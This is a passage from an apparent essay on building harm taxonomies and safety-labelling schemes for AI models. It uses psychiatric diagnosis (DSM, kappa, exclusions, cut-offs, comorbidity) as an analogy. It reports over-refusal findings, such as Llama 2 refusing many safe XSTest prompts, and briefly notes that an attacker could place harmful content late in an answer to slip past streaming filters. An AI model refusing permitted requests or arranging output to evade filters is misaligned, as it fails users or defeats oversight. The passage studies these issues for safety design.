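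Chatbot traffic probably works the same way, because few raters would flag a request for a soup recipe as harmful. If the raters in the example wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the harmless requests in ordinary traffic, kappa would be about 0.76, even with only 3% of requests harmful. A harm's rarity alone therefore doesn't predict kappa, which is another reason to test on cases from real use.

### What to report besides kappa

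In Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two people labelled 1,050 model responses. They agreed on 92.6%, with a kappa of 0.66. One flagged 161 responses and the other 103. From these totals one can work out the full table:

| | Annotator 2: harmful | Annotator 2: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator 1: harmful** | 93 | 68 | 161 |
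| **Annotator 1: safe** | 10 | 879 | 889 |
| **Total** | 103 | 947 | 1,050 |

In 68 of the 78 disagreements, Annotator 1 saw harm and Annotator 2 didn't. The two mostly differed about how bad a response has to be to count as harmful, which a clearer threshold might fix. If the disagreements had been evenly split, a builder would look for another cause. Percentage agreement and kappa don't distinguish these two patterns, so the four counts are worth publishing for every category.

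The counts also give separate rates of agreement for harmful and harmless labels. The rate for harmful labels is twice the number of cases both raters flagged, divided by their combined number of flags. Here that is 186 / 264, or 70%. The same calculation for harmless labels gives 96%. The rate for harmful labels matters most to a developer who plans to block whatever a rater flags.

Mishra and colleagues also report a "prevalence-adjusted" kappa of 0.85, which is meant to correct for rare labels. It assumes that chance agreement is always 50%, so it is only the raw percentage on a different scale (2 × 0.926 − 1). It shouldn't replace the ordinary kappa. In the invented example, it would be higher for ordinary traffic (about 0.80) than for the balanced set (about 0.73), even though two-thirds of the flags in ordinary traffic are wrong.

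A report also needs to describe how the researchers chose the cases. Mishra and colleagues used a Gemini model to label all 41,944 responses in their collection, and it flagged 3.66% of them. It flagged 15.5% of the 1,050 responses that people checked, so flagged responses were about four times as common in the checked sample as in the whole collection. Kappa for the collection could be quite different from kappa for the sample. Berlin and Swanda reweighted their results to handle a similar problem, as the DSM-5 team did.

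Results for each category are more useful than an average. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test for South Asian languages, compares GPT-4o's labels with human ones and reports kappas from 0.56 for ambiguous prompts to 0.71 for harmful instructions. For misinformation, kappa rose from 0.59 to 0.71 when the researchers gave partial credit for near misses. This suggests the labels often differed by only one step on the scale, such as between "ambiguous" and "unsafe".

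### Error, gap or difference of values

Oesterling and colleagues attribute some disagreement about safety labels to differences of values, which were not among Spitzer's five causes of diagnostic disagreement. Raters may disagree because they misunderstand the task, in which case they need better instructions or training. If the definition leaves a case open, somebody should write a ruling. Raters may also understand the definition but hold different views of what is harmful. More training won't resolve that, so somebody has to decide whose view the label should follow.

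To tell these apart, the researchers tried to infer each rater's rules from the labels alone. They listed concepts that might matter, such as a false claim or a model changing the subject, and had a model mark which ones appeared in each conversation. For each rater, they then fitted a short set of rules of the form "unsafe if the conversation contains A and B, or C", and compared it with rules fitted to experts' labels. To check the method, they told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules reflected the difference.

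They applied the method to DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by the same 123 people. Some raters had marked conversations as unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, even though their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. This is a plain and common error. In *Just a Strange Pic*, by Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 637 people rated AI-generated images, and many of their comments also judged the written prompt, despite instructions to concentrate on the image. The mistake can change many labels. In Mishra and colleagues' collection, labels for prompts and labels for responses agreed only 50.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.06, mostly because models had answered malicious prompts safely.

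Other DICES raters disagreed with the experts about replies that the instructions didn't clearly cover. Some marked a reply as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Others objected when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled both kinds of reply safe.

Wang and colleagues found gaps of this kind in the 5,372 comments from their raters. Some raters treated a distorted face as a sign of pain, and others as a technical fault. Some found red paint frightening because it looked like blood. The task had no instructions about image quality, so each rater had to decide whether it mattered. The comments can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, because raters commented on only about a sixth of the images they saw, and a third of the raters never commented.

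The same study shows that an unclear question can make raters appear to have different values. Raters scored each image from 0 to 4 for how harmful they found it, and again for how harmful they thought others would find it. Every group gave higher scores for others, but the gap varied. White raters averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, while Black raters averaged 1.09 and 1.23. If a task asks only "how harmful is this?", two people with identical views could give different answers because one is rating the harm to themselves and the other is rating the harm to other people.

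Some disagreements do seem to be about values. In one DICES conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered kindly before steering the conversation to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Raters with a degree objected when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, but those with a high school education or less did not. A majority vote would discard the smaller group's view in such cases. However, the researchers compared many groups on only 350 conversations, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They also warn against predicting an individual's judgement from group membership.

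Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, give a better idea of how much the rater's background matters. They had a model rewrite AIR-Bench prompts at 11 levels of harm, from innocent to extreme, and picked 150, mostly from the middle of the range. A hundred Americans each rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range. One such prompt was a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

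Features of the prompt, such as a risk to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to combine. The gap is partly due to the study's design, which used prompts that varied widely in severity. Even so, a builder can't recruit a few people from each demographic group and assume that the panel covers the range of opinion.

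Individual differences were larger than those traits suggest. When GPT-4.1 was given 100 of a person's own ratings, its predictions of that person's ratings for other prompts missed by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. Li and colleagues take this as a reason to adapt safety systems to individuals. Some of the improvement may reflect differences in how people use the rating scale. One person might give 80 to anything mildly worrying and another might save 80 for serious crimes, even if they agree about which requests a model should refuse.

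A builder can sort disputed cases by going back to the raters:

1. Ask each rater to label the case again after a few weeks, without showing the earlier answer. If the label changes, the first one may have been a slip or a guess.
2. Ask those who repeat their answer which passage of the definition they relied on. Somebody who overlooked a relevant passage, or judged the prompt instead of the reply, has made an error.
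3. If raters rely on different passages, or can't find one that applies, write a ruling and test it with new raters on similar cases.
4. If they agree on what the definition requires but still disagree about whether the case is harmful, record this as a difference of values.

Raters who are told to follow a ruling will mostly follow it, whatever they think of it, so better agreement in the third step doesn't show that the original dispute was only about wording. The fourth step therefore needs a separate question about the rater's own opinion.

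### Asking for a rule or for an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches to labelling. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply the view written in the guidelines instead of their own. In descriptive annotation, they give their own opinions, so the dataset works like a survey.

The researchers compared the approaches on 200 Twitter posts, with three groups of 20 people:

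| What the group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally found the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The people with the short definition agreed no better than those who gave their own opinions, and members of both groups tended to disagree about the same posts. This is a serious problem for the many harm taxonomies that define a category in a sentence or two. Their labels appear to follow a rule, but may be closer to the labellers' own opinions. The experiment covered one topic and one set of guidelines, so the size of the effect may differ for other categories.

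The case for prescriptive labels is that a developer needs a filter or model to behave consistently. When raters disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work, and the developer can act on either. Written guidelines also let outsiders see which view the system enforces and object to it. The drawbacks are that guidelines take work to write and may ignore the views of people who didn't help write them.

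Descriptive labels show which cases people dispute and how many users would accept a given decision. They suit research into what people consider harmful, and tests of whether the people subject to a policy find it acceptable. But a proper survey needs dozens or hundreds of raters from a defined population for each item. Sincere minority opinions are also hard to tell from careless answers, and averaging the answers into one label throws away the information the survey collected.

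Röttger and colleagues consider neither the descriptive nor the prescriptive approach better in general, but they advise against mixing the two without saying so. Labels for a refusal policy or a filter should be prescriptive, because the developer has to choose one behaviour and ought to state it. It is still worth running a smaller descriptive survey before writing the guidelines, to find the disputed cases, and another afterwards, to see where the finished rules differ from what people think.

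### Whether agreement among models can replace agreement among people

Models are cheaper than people, and Berlin and Swanda found that they agreed with each other more than people did when given the same long definition. A model can also agree with a person more closely than another person does. In the audit by Mishra and colleagues, the Gemini judge had a kappa of 0.83 with Annotator 1, compared with 0.66 between the two people. But the judge had mainly matched Annotator 1's threshold, flagging 163 responses to that person's 161. If the developer wanted Annotator 2's threshold, the judge flagged over 50% too many responses.

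Agreement between models is harder to interpret than agreement between people, because models may make the same mistakes for the same reasons. The example with rare harm assumed that the raters' errors were independent. If both raters were copies of one model and always agreed with each other, kappa would rise from 0.30 to 1, but nearly two-thirds of the flags would still be wrong. Berlin and Swanda use models from different companies for this reason. That helps, but those models probably learned from much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

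In an extreme case from *DisaBench*, Kim and colleagues ran two automated classifiers on the responses, a moderation filter from OpenAI and an older hate speech detector. One flagged 1% of the responses that people had labelled harmful and the other flagged 2%, so the two must have agreed on at least 97% of those responses while missing nearly all the harm. Neither classifier had the definitions of the disability categories. A current model that had them might do much better, but the builder would need disabled people's labels to find out.

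Disagreement between models is easier to use than agreement because it can reveal unclear passages in a definition, as it did for Berlin and Swanda. Oesterling and colleagues found disagreement even between models from the same company, so similar training doesn't always produce the same answer.

A builder can also test whether models agree because of the definition or because of their training. The builder reverses one of the rulings, for example by declaring that insults aimed at fictional characters do count as harassment, and has the models label the same cases again. If their labels don't change, the definition didn't make them agree. GPT-4o changed its labels when Oesterling and colleagues told it to treat weapons as safe, but a model that follows an unusual instruction about one subject might ignore one about another.

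Models can therefore do much of the work of finding unclear wording. They can also do routine labelling in a category once people have labelled a fair sample of it and the models' labels have matched theirs on both harmful and harmless cases. But agreement among models can't establish that a definition captures what people regard as harm. For a category such as pity, a builder would need disabled raters even if every model gave the same answer.

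## Drawing boundaries, thresholds and leftover categories

Defining a category means deciding where it ends. Some cases just outside it are normal, some belong to a neighbouring category, and some are clearly abnormal but fit no listed category. Psychiatrists have argued over all three boundaries, and their fiercest recent argument was about grief.

### Grief and the diagnosis of depression

Grieving people often sleep badly, eat little and lose interest in things. Up to half of them reach the five-symptom threshold for major depression, according to a 1968 study cited in *DSM-5, psychiatric epidemiology and the false positives problem* (Wakefield, 2015). From 1980 the DSM therefore contained a bereavement exclusion. Under the DSM-IV version, quoted in *Seeking Legitimacy for DSM-5* (Sabin and Daniels, 2017), clinicians did not diagnose depression if the symptoms followed the death of a loved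 one and had lasted no more than two months. The exclusion did not apply if the patient had suicidal thoughts, psychotic symptoms, slowed movement, a morbid preoccupation with worthlessness or marked difficulty functioning.

The APA removed the exclusion in DSM-5. Its work group argued that grief-related depression had the same symptoms and responded to the same treatment as any other depression, according to Psychiatric News' *APA Responds to N.Y. Times Article on Proposed DSM Change* (2012). Nearly all depression follows some bad event, so the group saw little sense in an exception for one kind of event. Supporters of the removal also feared that the exclusion could lead to deaths. Pies (2014) puts the suicide rate in major depression at about 4%, and points out that some patients hide suicidal thoughts because they fear being committed. A widow with severe insomnia and weight loss might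 also go undiagnosed, since neither symptom could override the exclusion.

Wakefield thinks the evidence favoured keeping the exclusion. The claim about treatment rested on one small study without a control group, in which bereaved people on medication improved about as much as bereaved people usually do without it. In survey data, people covered by the exclusion later had no more depression, suicide attempts or anxiety disorders than people who had never been depressed. Pies replies that these surveys relied on people's memories, and that the researchers hadn't matched the excluded group with other depressed people for severity or duration. Pies prefers a study of 102 depressed young people, in which depression soon after a parent's death looked much like other depression. But Pies describes that group only by when the depression began, so it may include people the exclusion would not have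 covered.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. The exclusion did not apply to anyone with the gravest symptoms, so the people it covered were bound to do better than average. Pies argues that this makes the surveys poor evidence that bereavement itself produces a milder depression. They are still good evidence that the rule identified people who would recover, as it was meant to. If singling out death was arbitrary, the APA could have extended the exclusion to divorce or redundancy instead of deleting it. Wakefield cites research suggesting that those losses can also cause normal reactions that resemble depression.

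Sabin and Daniels argue that the real disagreement was over which mistake is worse. Both sides would have reassured a grieving patient and treated a depressed one. Supporters of removing the bereavement exclusion worried most about missing a dangerous illness, while Allen Frances and other opponents worried that doctors would medicate ordinary sorrow. Pies notes that only 0.5% of people in a large American survey had depression that the exclusion covered. That amounts to about a million adults nationwide.

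DSM-5 replaced the bereavement rule with a note on how grief usually differs from depression, such as that grieving people tend to keep their self-esteem. Wakefield objects that the note doesn't specify which symptoms should count, so survey researchers can't apply it. WHO kept a bereavement rule. Mario Maj, who chaired the ICD-11 group on mood disorders, explains in *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* that a depressive episode must not be "better accounted for by bereavement". The same widow could therefore be diagnosed with depression under one manual and not under the other.

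Psychiatrists also had to decide when grief itself becomes a disorder. DSM-5 listed a persistent grief disorder only as a condition for further study. *Prolonged grief*, written while the disorder had that status, warns that doctors might give antidepressants too early to people in ordinary grief, and might fail to recognise disabling grief that needed its own kind of therapy. WHO added prolonged grief disorder to ICD-11 in 2018, and the APA added it to DSM-5-TR in 2022. According to *Bereavement issues and prolonged grief disorder*, the ICD-11 diagnosis requires six months of grief, the DSM-5-TR diagnosis requires twelve, and the two sets of criteria overlap only moderately.

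### Smaller exclusions

Wakefield lists several other DSM-5 exclusions that caused far less argument. A person no longer has insomnia disorder if a neighbour's television keeps them awake, because the criteria now require an adequate opportunity to sleep. A child who defies only a brother or sister no longer qualifies for oppositional defiant disorder. To make these changes, someone had to think of a normal case that met the old criteria and write a clause to exclude it, which required no new data.

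Another way to exclude normal cases is to require an extra feature. In one survey, 71% of people who met the criteria for bipolar I disorder did not have it, mostly because they had been irritable for an ordinary reason. DSM-5 now requires increased activity or energy as well as the change in mood. The same two methods work for harm categories. A builder can exclude a context, such as a user checking their own computer for spyware, or require a second feature besides an alarming word.

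### One alcohol disorder instead of two

DSM-IV had two alcohol diagnoses, dependence and abuse. Dependence required three of seven symptoms, such as withdrawal. Abuse required one of four problems, such as drinking in dangerous situations, and clinicians could diagnose it only in people who were not dependent. As a result, a person with two symptoms of dependence and no sign of abuse had no diagnosis, while somebody who sometimes drove after drinking did.

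Hasin, O'Brien and colleagues (2013) explain in *DSM-5 Criteria for Substance Use Disorders* why the APA merged substance abuse and dependence. They examined 39 articles covering more than 200,000 people. The problems that defined abuse were mixed in with the symptoms of dependence across the whole severity scale, rather than clustered at the mild end as they should have been if abuse were a milder condition. The work group combined the two lists, dropped legal problems because they added little information, and added craving. The statistical case for craving was weak, but clinicians liked it and the group thought it might become a target for treatment.

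That made 11 criteria, and the data showed no natural point at which to draw a line. The group chose two, mainly because it kept the number of diagnoses close to the old total for abuse and dependence combined:

| Drinkers in the sample | DSM-IV, either diagnosis | DSM-5, two or more criteria | Three or more criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| US general population, past year | 10% | 11% | 6% |
| Emergency departments in several countries | 21% | 21% | 15% |
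| Patients in an American city | 47% | 49% | 46% |

Raising the cut-off from two to three would have removed nearly half the diagnoses in the general population but only about one in sixteen among the patients. The choice of cut-off matters most where mild cases are common. A harm test made of blatantly malicious prompts resembles the patient sample, so a developer would learn little from it about how a cut-off will affect ordinary users.

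DSM-5 grades alcohol use disorder as mild with two or three criteria, moderate with four or five, and severe with six or more. Wakefield objects to the mild grade. The APA had dropped abuse as a separate diagnosis because the evidence for it was poor, then chose a threshold that kept the total number of diagnoses about as high as before. Somebody who drives after drinking and argues with their spouse about it can now qualify for the diagnosis. The work group answered that doctors need to identify mild cases too, and that the grades show which cases are mild. That is a fair defence as long as people report the grade. According to *Genetics of substance use disorders*, a threshold of four criteria best matches the old dependence diagnosis, so a study that reports only "alcohol use disorder" may include many people whom earlier studies of dependence would have left out.

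The merger wasn't inevitable, since ICD-11 still separates harmful drinking from dependence, as *Old and New Biomarkers of Alcohol Abuse* notes. It also didn't guarantee agreement between clinicians. The merged diagnosis had a kappa of 0.40 at the one site that tested it in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*.

### Asperger's disorder and autism

DSM-5 also merged Asperger's disorder, autistic disorder and two related diagnoses into autism spectrum disorder. One reason was that clinics couldn't apply the old distinctions consistently. In 2012 Catherine Lord and colleagues found that 12 university clinics differed widely in which of the diagnoses they gave, even though their patients had similar scores on standard tests.

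But the APA changed the outer boundary at the same time. The new criteria require all three difficulties with social communication, plus at least two of four kinds of repetitive or sensory behaviour. James McPartland and colleagues applied a draft of the criteria to records from the early 1990s and found that only about 61% of people with one of the old diagnoses would still qualify. For Asperger's disorder, the figure was 25%. Marisela Huerta and colleagues applied the draft to parents' reports on more than 4,000 children and found that 91% would qualify.

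The records McPartland used were not designed for the new criteria and lacked some relevant details, so 61% is probably too low. The APA nevertheless protected existing patients by adding a note that anyone with a well-established earlier diagnosis should receive the new one.

A taxonomy builder who merges two categories should keep that decision separate from any change to their outer boundary. Berlin and Swanda's annotators split evenly over whether a racist note to a classmate was harassment. A single "abuse" category covering harassment and hate speech would end that dispute, but the label would no longer show which kind of abuse a case involves. If the builder also tightens the definition, some cases will no longer count as abuse at all. Relabelling a sample of old cases after each change shows the effect of each one separately.

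### Cases that fit no category

DSM-IV's "not otherwise specified" label was meant for leftover cases, patients who were clearly unwell but did not meet the full criteria for any specific disorder. In 2005 Christopher Fairburn and Kristin Bohn pooled studies of outpatients with eating disorders and found that about 60% had this diagnosis, more than had anorexia and bulimia combined.

Many of these patients had only just missed a defined category. A woman could be dangerously underweight and terrified of gaining weight, but not qualify for a diagnosis of anorexia because she still had periods. Others regularly binged without purging, a recognisable pattern that had no diagnosis of its own. DSM-5 dropped the requirement about periods, lowered the required frequency of bingeing and purging for bulimia from twice a week to once, and made binge eating disorder a full diagnosis. When researchers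 applied both manuals to the same patients, far fewer fell into the leftover category under DSM-5.

A large leftover category can mean that a threshold is too strict or that a category is missing, and taxonomy builders have to read the cases to find out which. DSM-5 makes this easier by splitting the old "not otherwise specified" label in two. Clinicians who use "other specified" record why the patient fits no defined disorder, while those who use "unspecified" give no reason. An "other" label in a harm taxonomy could likewise require a short written reason.

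Alcohol abuse had its own criteria, but it also worked as a leftover category because clinicians could diagnose it only in people without dependence. Hasin reports that agreement on abuse was much lower than on dependence, and improved when researchers assessed abuse independently of dependence. If two clinicians disagree about whether a drinker is dependent, they will usually disagree about abuse too, even if they see the same problems. A harm label that applies only when no other label does will pick up disagreements about the other labels in the same way.

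The lowest level of a rating scale can also become a leftover category. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each incident on five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", in each of 13 harm categories. The lowest level includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so an incident that caused no psychological harm gets the same rating as one where no reporter asked about such harm.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

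Requests such as "how do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program, lie on the boundary between a harm category and normal use. XSTest, a set of prompts first published in 2023, has 250 safe requests of this kind and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. In the original tests, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe requests outright and GPT-4 refused about 6%. Both models are long out of date, but the figures show how differently two developers had drawn the boundary. The unsafe requests are essential because a model that answered everything would score perfectly on the safe ones.

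More recently, Mishra and colleagues gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models. The source datasets had labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 8.5% of all prompts drew a harmful answer from at least one model, and 18 drew one from all seven. At least 93% of the answers to prompts labelled malicious were safe. The researchers conclude that a filter that rejects every such prompt would block mostly safe interactions.

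This isn't an over-refusal rate, though, because a refusal counts as a safe answer. Someone who wants to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi loses little if a filter blocks a request the model would have declined anyway. Many of the malicious labels also marked attempts to override a model's instructions, which people can make without asking for anything harmful.

The study's comparison of filters is stronger evidence for looking at the answer. The researchers trained several filters on the same data, then tested them with and without the model's answer. Their test set had 6,998 answers, about 249 of them harmful. The published rates imply these approximate counts for two of the filters:

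| Filter and what it read | Harmful answers caught | Harmful answers missed | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, prompt only | 152 | 97 | 175 |
| DeBERTa, prompt and answer | 188 | 61 | 104 |
| Llama Guard, prompt only | 212 | 37 | 2,770 |
| Llama Guard, prompt and answer | 218 | 31 | 73 |

Both filters missed less and flagged less by mistake when they could see the answer than when they saw only the prompt. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the prompt-only setup, because the researchers had trained the filters with answers included. The test labels also came from a single language model.

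A filter can work before the answer is complete. Given only the first 30% of an answer, the filters reached roughly 85% to 95% of their score on whole answers, using a measure that combines missed harms and false alarms. But a user may see some harmful text before the filter stops it, and an attacker could try to get the model to put the harmful part at the end. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a system could still block prompts in the most severe categories. They did not test a complete system that stops answers midway.

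### OpenAI's move to judging the output

Dual-use questions are harder to handle than misleading words because the same answer can help both harmless and dangerous users. A question about how a disease spreads might come from a nurse or from someone planning an attack. If a model can only comply or refuse, its response depends on a guess about who is asking.

OpenAI changed its approach in August 2025, with the release of GPT-5. Its earlier models had learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer it fully or refuse. The new method, which OpenAI calls safe completions, applies the safety policy to the output. Training rewards the model for the most helpful answer it can give within the policy, and penalises serious violations more than minor ones. The nurse and the attacker can both get a general explanation of transmission, but not the details that would make an attack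 easier. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, GPT-5 was safer and more helpful on dual-use questions than its earlier model o3, and that its remaining mistakes were less severe.

The method works best when harmful detail can be separated from useful explanation. It works less well when an ordinary answer, such as a person's address, becomes harmful because of who will use it, or when a user could combine several harmless answers into something harmful. In these cases a developer still needs to judge intent separately, as Berlin and Swanda recommend.

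### A worked category: covert tracking

Suppose a builder is writing a category for covert tracking of people. The definition could borrow the structure of the old rule for depression, with an inclusion rule, exclusions and conditions that override them:

- **Inclusion.** The answer would help somebody locate or monitor a particular person who hasn't agreed to it.
- **Exclusions.** The category leaves out help for people who fear they are being tracked, parents' supervision of young children, and fiction or research without working instructions.
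- **Override.** An exclusion lapses if the conversation shows that the person has tried to get away from the user or that a court has barred contact.
- **Remainder.** If a rater thinks an answer is harmful but no rule covers it, the rater marks it "other" and writes down why.

The severity scale runs from 0 to 4:

| Level | What the answer would provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that helps to track anyone |
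| 1 | General facts, such as what the law allows |
| 2 | Ordinary product help, with no sign of whom the user wants to track |
| 3 | Practical help aimed at a person who hasn't agreed |
| 4 | The same help, with signs that the person is in danger from the user |

The model withholds practical help from level 3 upwards. Paired cases then show raters where the line falls:

| Answer | Withhold | What differs |
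|---|---|---|
| A woman asks how to check her car for a tracker. | A man asks how to stop his ex-wife finding the tracker in her car. | Who is being tracked |
| Four hikers want to share their locations. | Three of them want to follow the fourth without telling her. | Consent |
| A novelist wants a scene in which a husband spies on his wife's phone. | The novelist also wants the exact steps, so that they work on a real phone. | Working instructions |
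| A father wants to see where his eight-year-old is. | He adds that a court has barred him from contact with the child. | The override |

These rules don't settle every case. A daughter may want to track her father, who has dementia, wanders off and can no longer give meaningful consent. The inclusion rule covers her request, but many people would want the model to help her. The builder should decide this case and add the ruling to the list.

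### What happens when the cut-off moves

In practice a rater has to estimate the level, and some estimates will be wrong. Suppose 1,000 requests about tracking reach the model, and a full answer would be harmful for 100 of them (all the numbers here are invented). Depending on the cut-off, the results might be:

| Refuse at this score or above | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused | Extra wrongful refusals for each extra harm caught |
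|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 5 | – |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 150 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 400 | 31 |

Lowering the cut-off from 3 to 2 catches 20 more harmful requests and refuses 110 more harmless ones, or 5.5 for each harm caught. The change is worthwhile only if a missed harm is more than 5.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. More generally, if *p* is the chance that a request with a given score is harmful, a model should refuse when:

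cost of a missed harm / cost of a wrongful refusal > (1 − *p*) / *p*

A developer who thinks a missed harm is ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal would refuse at 2, and one who thinks it is four times as bad would refuse at 3. Every cut-off implies such a ratio, even if nobody has written it down. The two sides in the bereavement dispute disagreed about a similar ratio. The ratio should also differ between categories, since preventing help with a weapon that could kill thousands justifies many more wrongful refusals than preventing help with a petty fraud.

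The right cut-off also depends on how common harm is. If only 10 of the 1,000 requests were harmful and the rater was just as accurate, lowering the cut-off from 3 to 2 would cause about 60 wrongful refusals for each additional harmful request caught. A cut-off tuned on a test set full of harmful requests would lead to far too many refusals in ordinary use.

A third option, a limited answer, can improve the trade-off. Suppose the model refuses at 3, and at 2 explains how location sharing works but not how to hide it. If that explanation satisfies 80 of the 110 harmless users with a score of 2 and doesn't help 18 of the 20 harmful ones, the model misses 12 harms in total and fails 70 harmless users. If it refused outright at 2 as well, it would miss 10 harms and fail 150 harmless users.

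### Categories or a graded scale

A severity score alone doesn't show who has a disorder. A parent's grief for a child is severe and normal, and some disorders are mild. This is a problem for recording only a score when the data show no natural threshold. The DSM-5 task force had hoped to go a long way toward replacing categories with scores. Wakefield explains that scales are appealing because every patient has a position on them, so nobody is left over or squeezed into a category.

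Harm scales have the same weakness. A question about how a massacre unfolded is grim but usually harmless, while a polite request to reset somebody else's password may be part of a theft. A rater who scores how alarming each one sounds will get both wrong. The builder needs the inclusion rule to establish the kind of harm before using the scale to measure how much of it there is.

Scales do not remove disagreement either, as MIT's two reviewers found when they rated severity. Adding a middle category is a more modest step. The safety filter Qwen3Guard, for example, sorts text into safe, unsafe and "controversial", but each developer still has to decide what to do with the controversial cases.

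The main advantage of a scale is that a developer who keeps the scores can move the cut-off later without relabelling anything. A children's tutoring service and a security company could use the same scores with different cut-offs. But each score still has to lead to an action. A doctor whose patient meets three criteria for alcohol use disorder must decide whether to offer treatment, and a model has to answer, give a limited answer or refuse. A refusal policy with three actions needs only two cut-offs. Finer levels are worth the raters' time only if someone will use them to move a cut-off or to measure how serious the failures were.

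## Handling cases that fit several categories

A user might ask for an email that poses as a bank to get a neighbour's account details. The request fits two categories, fraud and invasion of privacy. A psychiatric patient who is depressed, anxious and drinking heavily can also fit several diagnoses. Psychiatrists call this comorbidity, a term the physician Alvan Feinstein introduced in 1970 for a distinct additional illness in somebody who already has one. The amount of comorbidity depends on the diagnostic manual as well as the patients, because a manual's rules can exclude a second diagnosis that the symptoms would otherwise justify.

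### When one diagnosis overrides another

The first DSM was based on the assumption that most patients had one basic disorder. *The conceptual evolution of exclusion rules in the DSM* (Cooper, 2026) recounts that psychiatrists added a qualifying phrase for any other features, as in "anxiety reaction with depressive features". This suited the hospitals, whose punched-card records could generally hold only one diagnosis per patient. The second edition dropped the phrases because the ICD's codes had no room for them, and it gave patchy guidance on when to make two diagnoses.

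DSM-III handled overlapping diagnoses by ranking the disorders. Organic disorders, such as those caused by brain damage, came first, followed by schizophrenia, mood disorders and anxiety disorders. A disorder could account for the symptoms of anything below it, so a patient with major depression who also worried constantly was diagnosed only with depression. About 60% of the manual's disorders had a rule of this kind. The rules made diagnosis more consistent in principle, but they were hard to follow. For example, schizophrenia ruled out agoraphobia but not social phobia, for no obvious reason. The psychiatrist Andrew Skodol wrote that a clinician who tried to apply the rules was "likely to sink into a morass of confusion and apathy".

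Researchers tested the ranking with data from the Epidemiologic Catchment Area study, a large American survey. If the ranking was right, people with a higher-ranked disorder should often have the symptoms of lower-ranked ones. In 1984 Jeffrey Boyd and colleagues found that they did, but that having any disorder also raised the odds of having any other, whatever the ranking. Another study found that relatives of people with both depression and anxiety had a raised risk of anxiety disorders, which suggests that the anxiety was more than a feature of the depression. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* points out that a strict hierarchy would have hidden much of this information. The 1987 revision removed many of the rules against diagnosing anxiety disorders alongside mood disorders.

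Later editions removed more of the rules against diagnosing two disorders together. DSM-5 let clinicians diagnose generalised anxiety disorder alongside depression, and that change alone raised the estimated share of people who ever have the anxiety disorder by 37%. DSM-5 also let autistic people receive a diagnosis of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Under the old rule, insurers had often refused to pay for treating their ADHD symptoms.

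Many exclusion rules survive, though. Slade and Andrews (2002), in *Exclusion criteria in the diagnostic classifications of DSM-IV and ICD-10*, found them in almost every category of both manuals, with little evidence that the hierarchy they created was meaningful. Cooper notes that the current DSM's introduction no longer gives a general reason for them.

### How common overlap is, and how much of it the manuals create

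With fewer exclusions in force, surveys found extensive overlap between disorders. The National Comorbidity Survey interviewed Americans aged 15 to 54 and found that nearly half had experienced at least one disorder in their lives (Kessler, McGonagle and Zhao, 1994). The 14% who had experienced three or more accounted for over half of all the disorders. Among people with major depression, 51% also had an anxiety disorder and only 26% had no other mental disorder.

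A second national survey, with interviews from 2001 to 2003, looked at the past year. About 26% of adults had at least one disorder:

| Disorders in the past year | Share of people with any disorder | Share of these classed as serious |
|---|---|---|
| One | 55% | 10% |
| Two | 22% | 26% |
| Three or more | 23% | 50% |

People with several disorders were much more likely to be seriously ill, partly because of how "serious" was defined. A person could meet the definition if any one of their disorders had kept them from their normal role for 30 days, so each additional disorder gave them another chance to meet it.

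The psychiatrist Mario Maj argued in 2005 that "comorbidity" is usually the wrong word, because nobody knows whether two psychiatric diagnoses reflect two illnesses or two aspects of one. Maj accepted that standard interviews pick up problems that doctors used to miss. But four features of the modern manuals also produce extra diagnoses:

- DSM-III's designers followed an unstated rule that no symptom should appear in more than one disorder. Anxiety is common in depression but isn't among the criteria for it, so recording the anxiety may take a second diagnosis.
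- The manuals divide disorders ever more finely, and a patient who falls across an artificial boundary gets a diagnosis from each side.
- Few rules now let one diagnosis absorb another.
- Lists of equally weighted criteria convey less of a disorder's overall character than the old descriptions did, so clinicians are less inclined to choose between diagnoses.

Maj feared that doctors would prescribe a drug for each diagnosis and lose sight of the whole patient. Even if the argument is right, mental disorders may have real boundaries that the manuals have put in the wrong place, or some disorders may have clear boundaries and others none.

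A harm taxonomy can create overlap in the same way. If a builder splits fraud into phishing, impersonation and identity theft, a fake bank email that had one label now gets three. Overlap can also be real, as when a user asks for a scam script and, an hour later in the same conversation, for ways to hurt themselves. Labelling a sample message by message helps to tell these two kinds of overlap apart. If the same two labels often apply to the same sentence, the categories probably describe different aspects of one act. Both may still be worth keeping, but the builder shouldn't count them as two incidents.

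### How overlap lowers agreement

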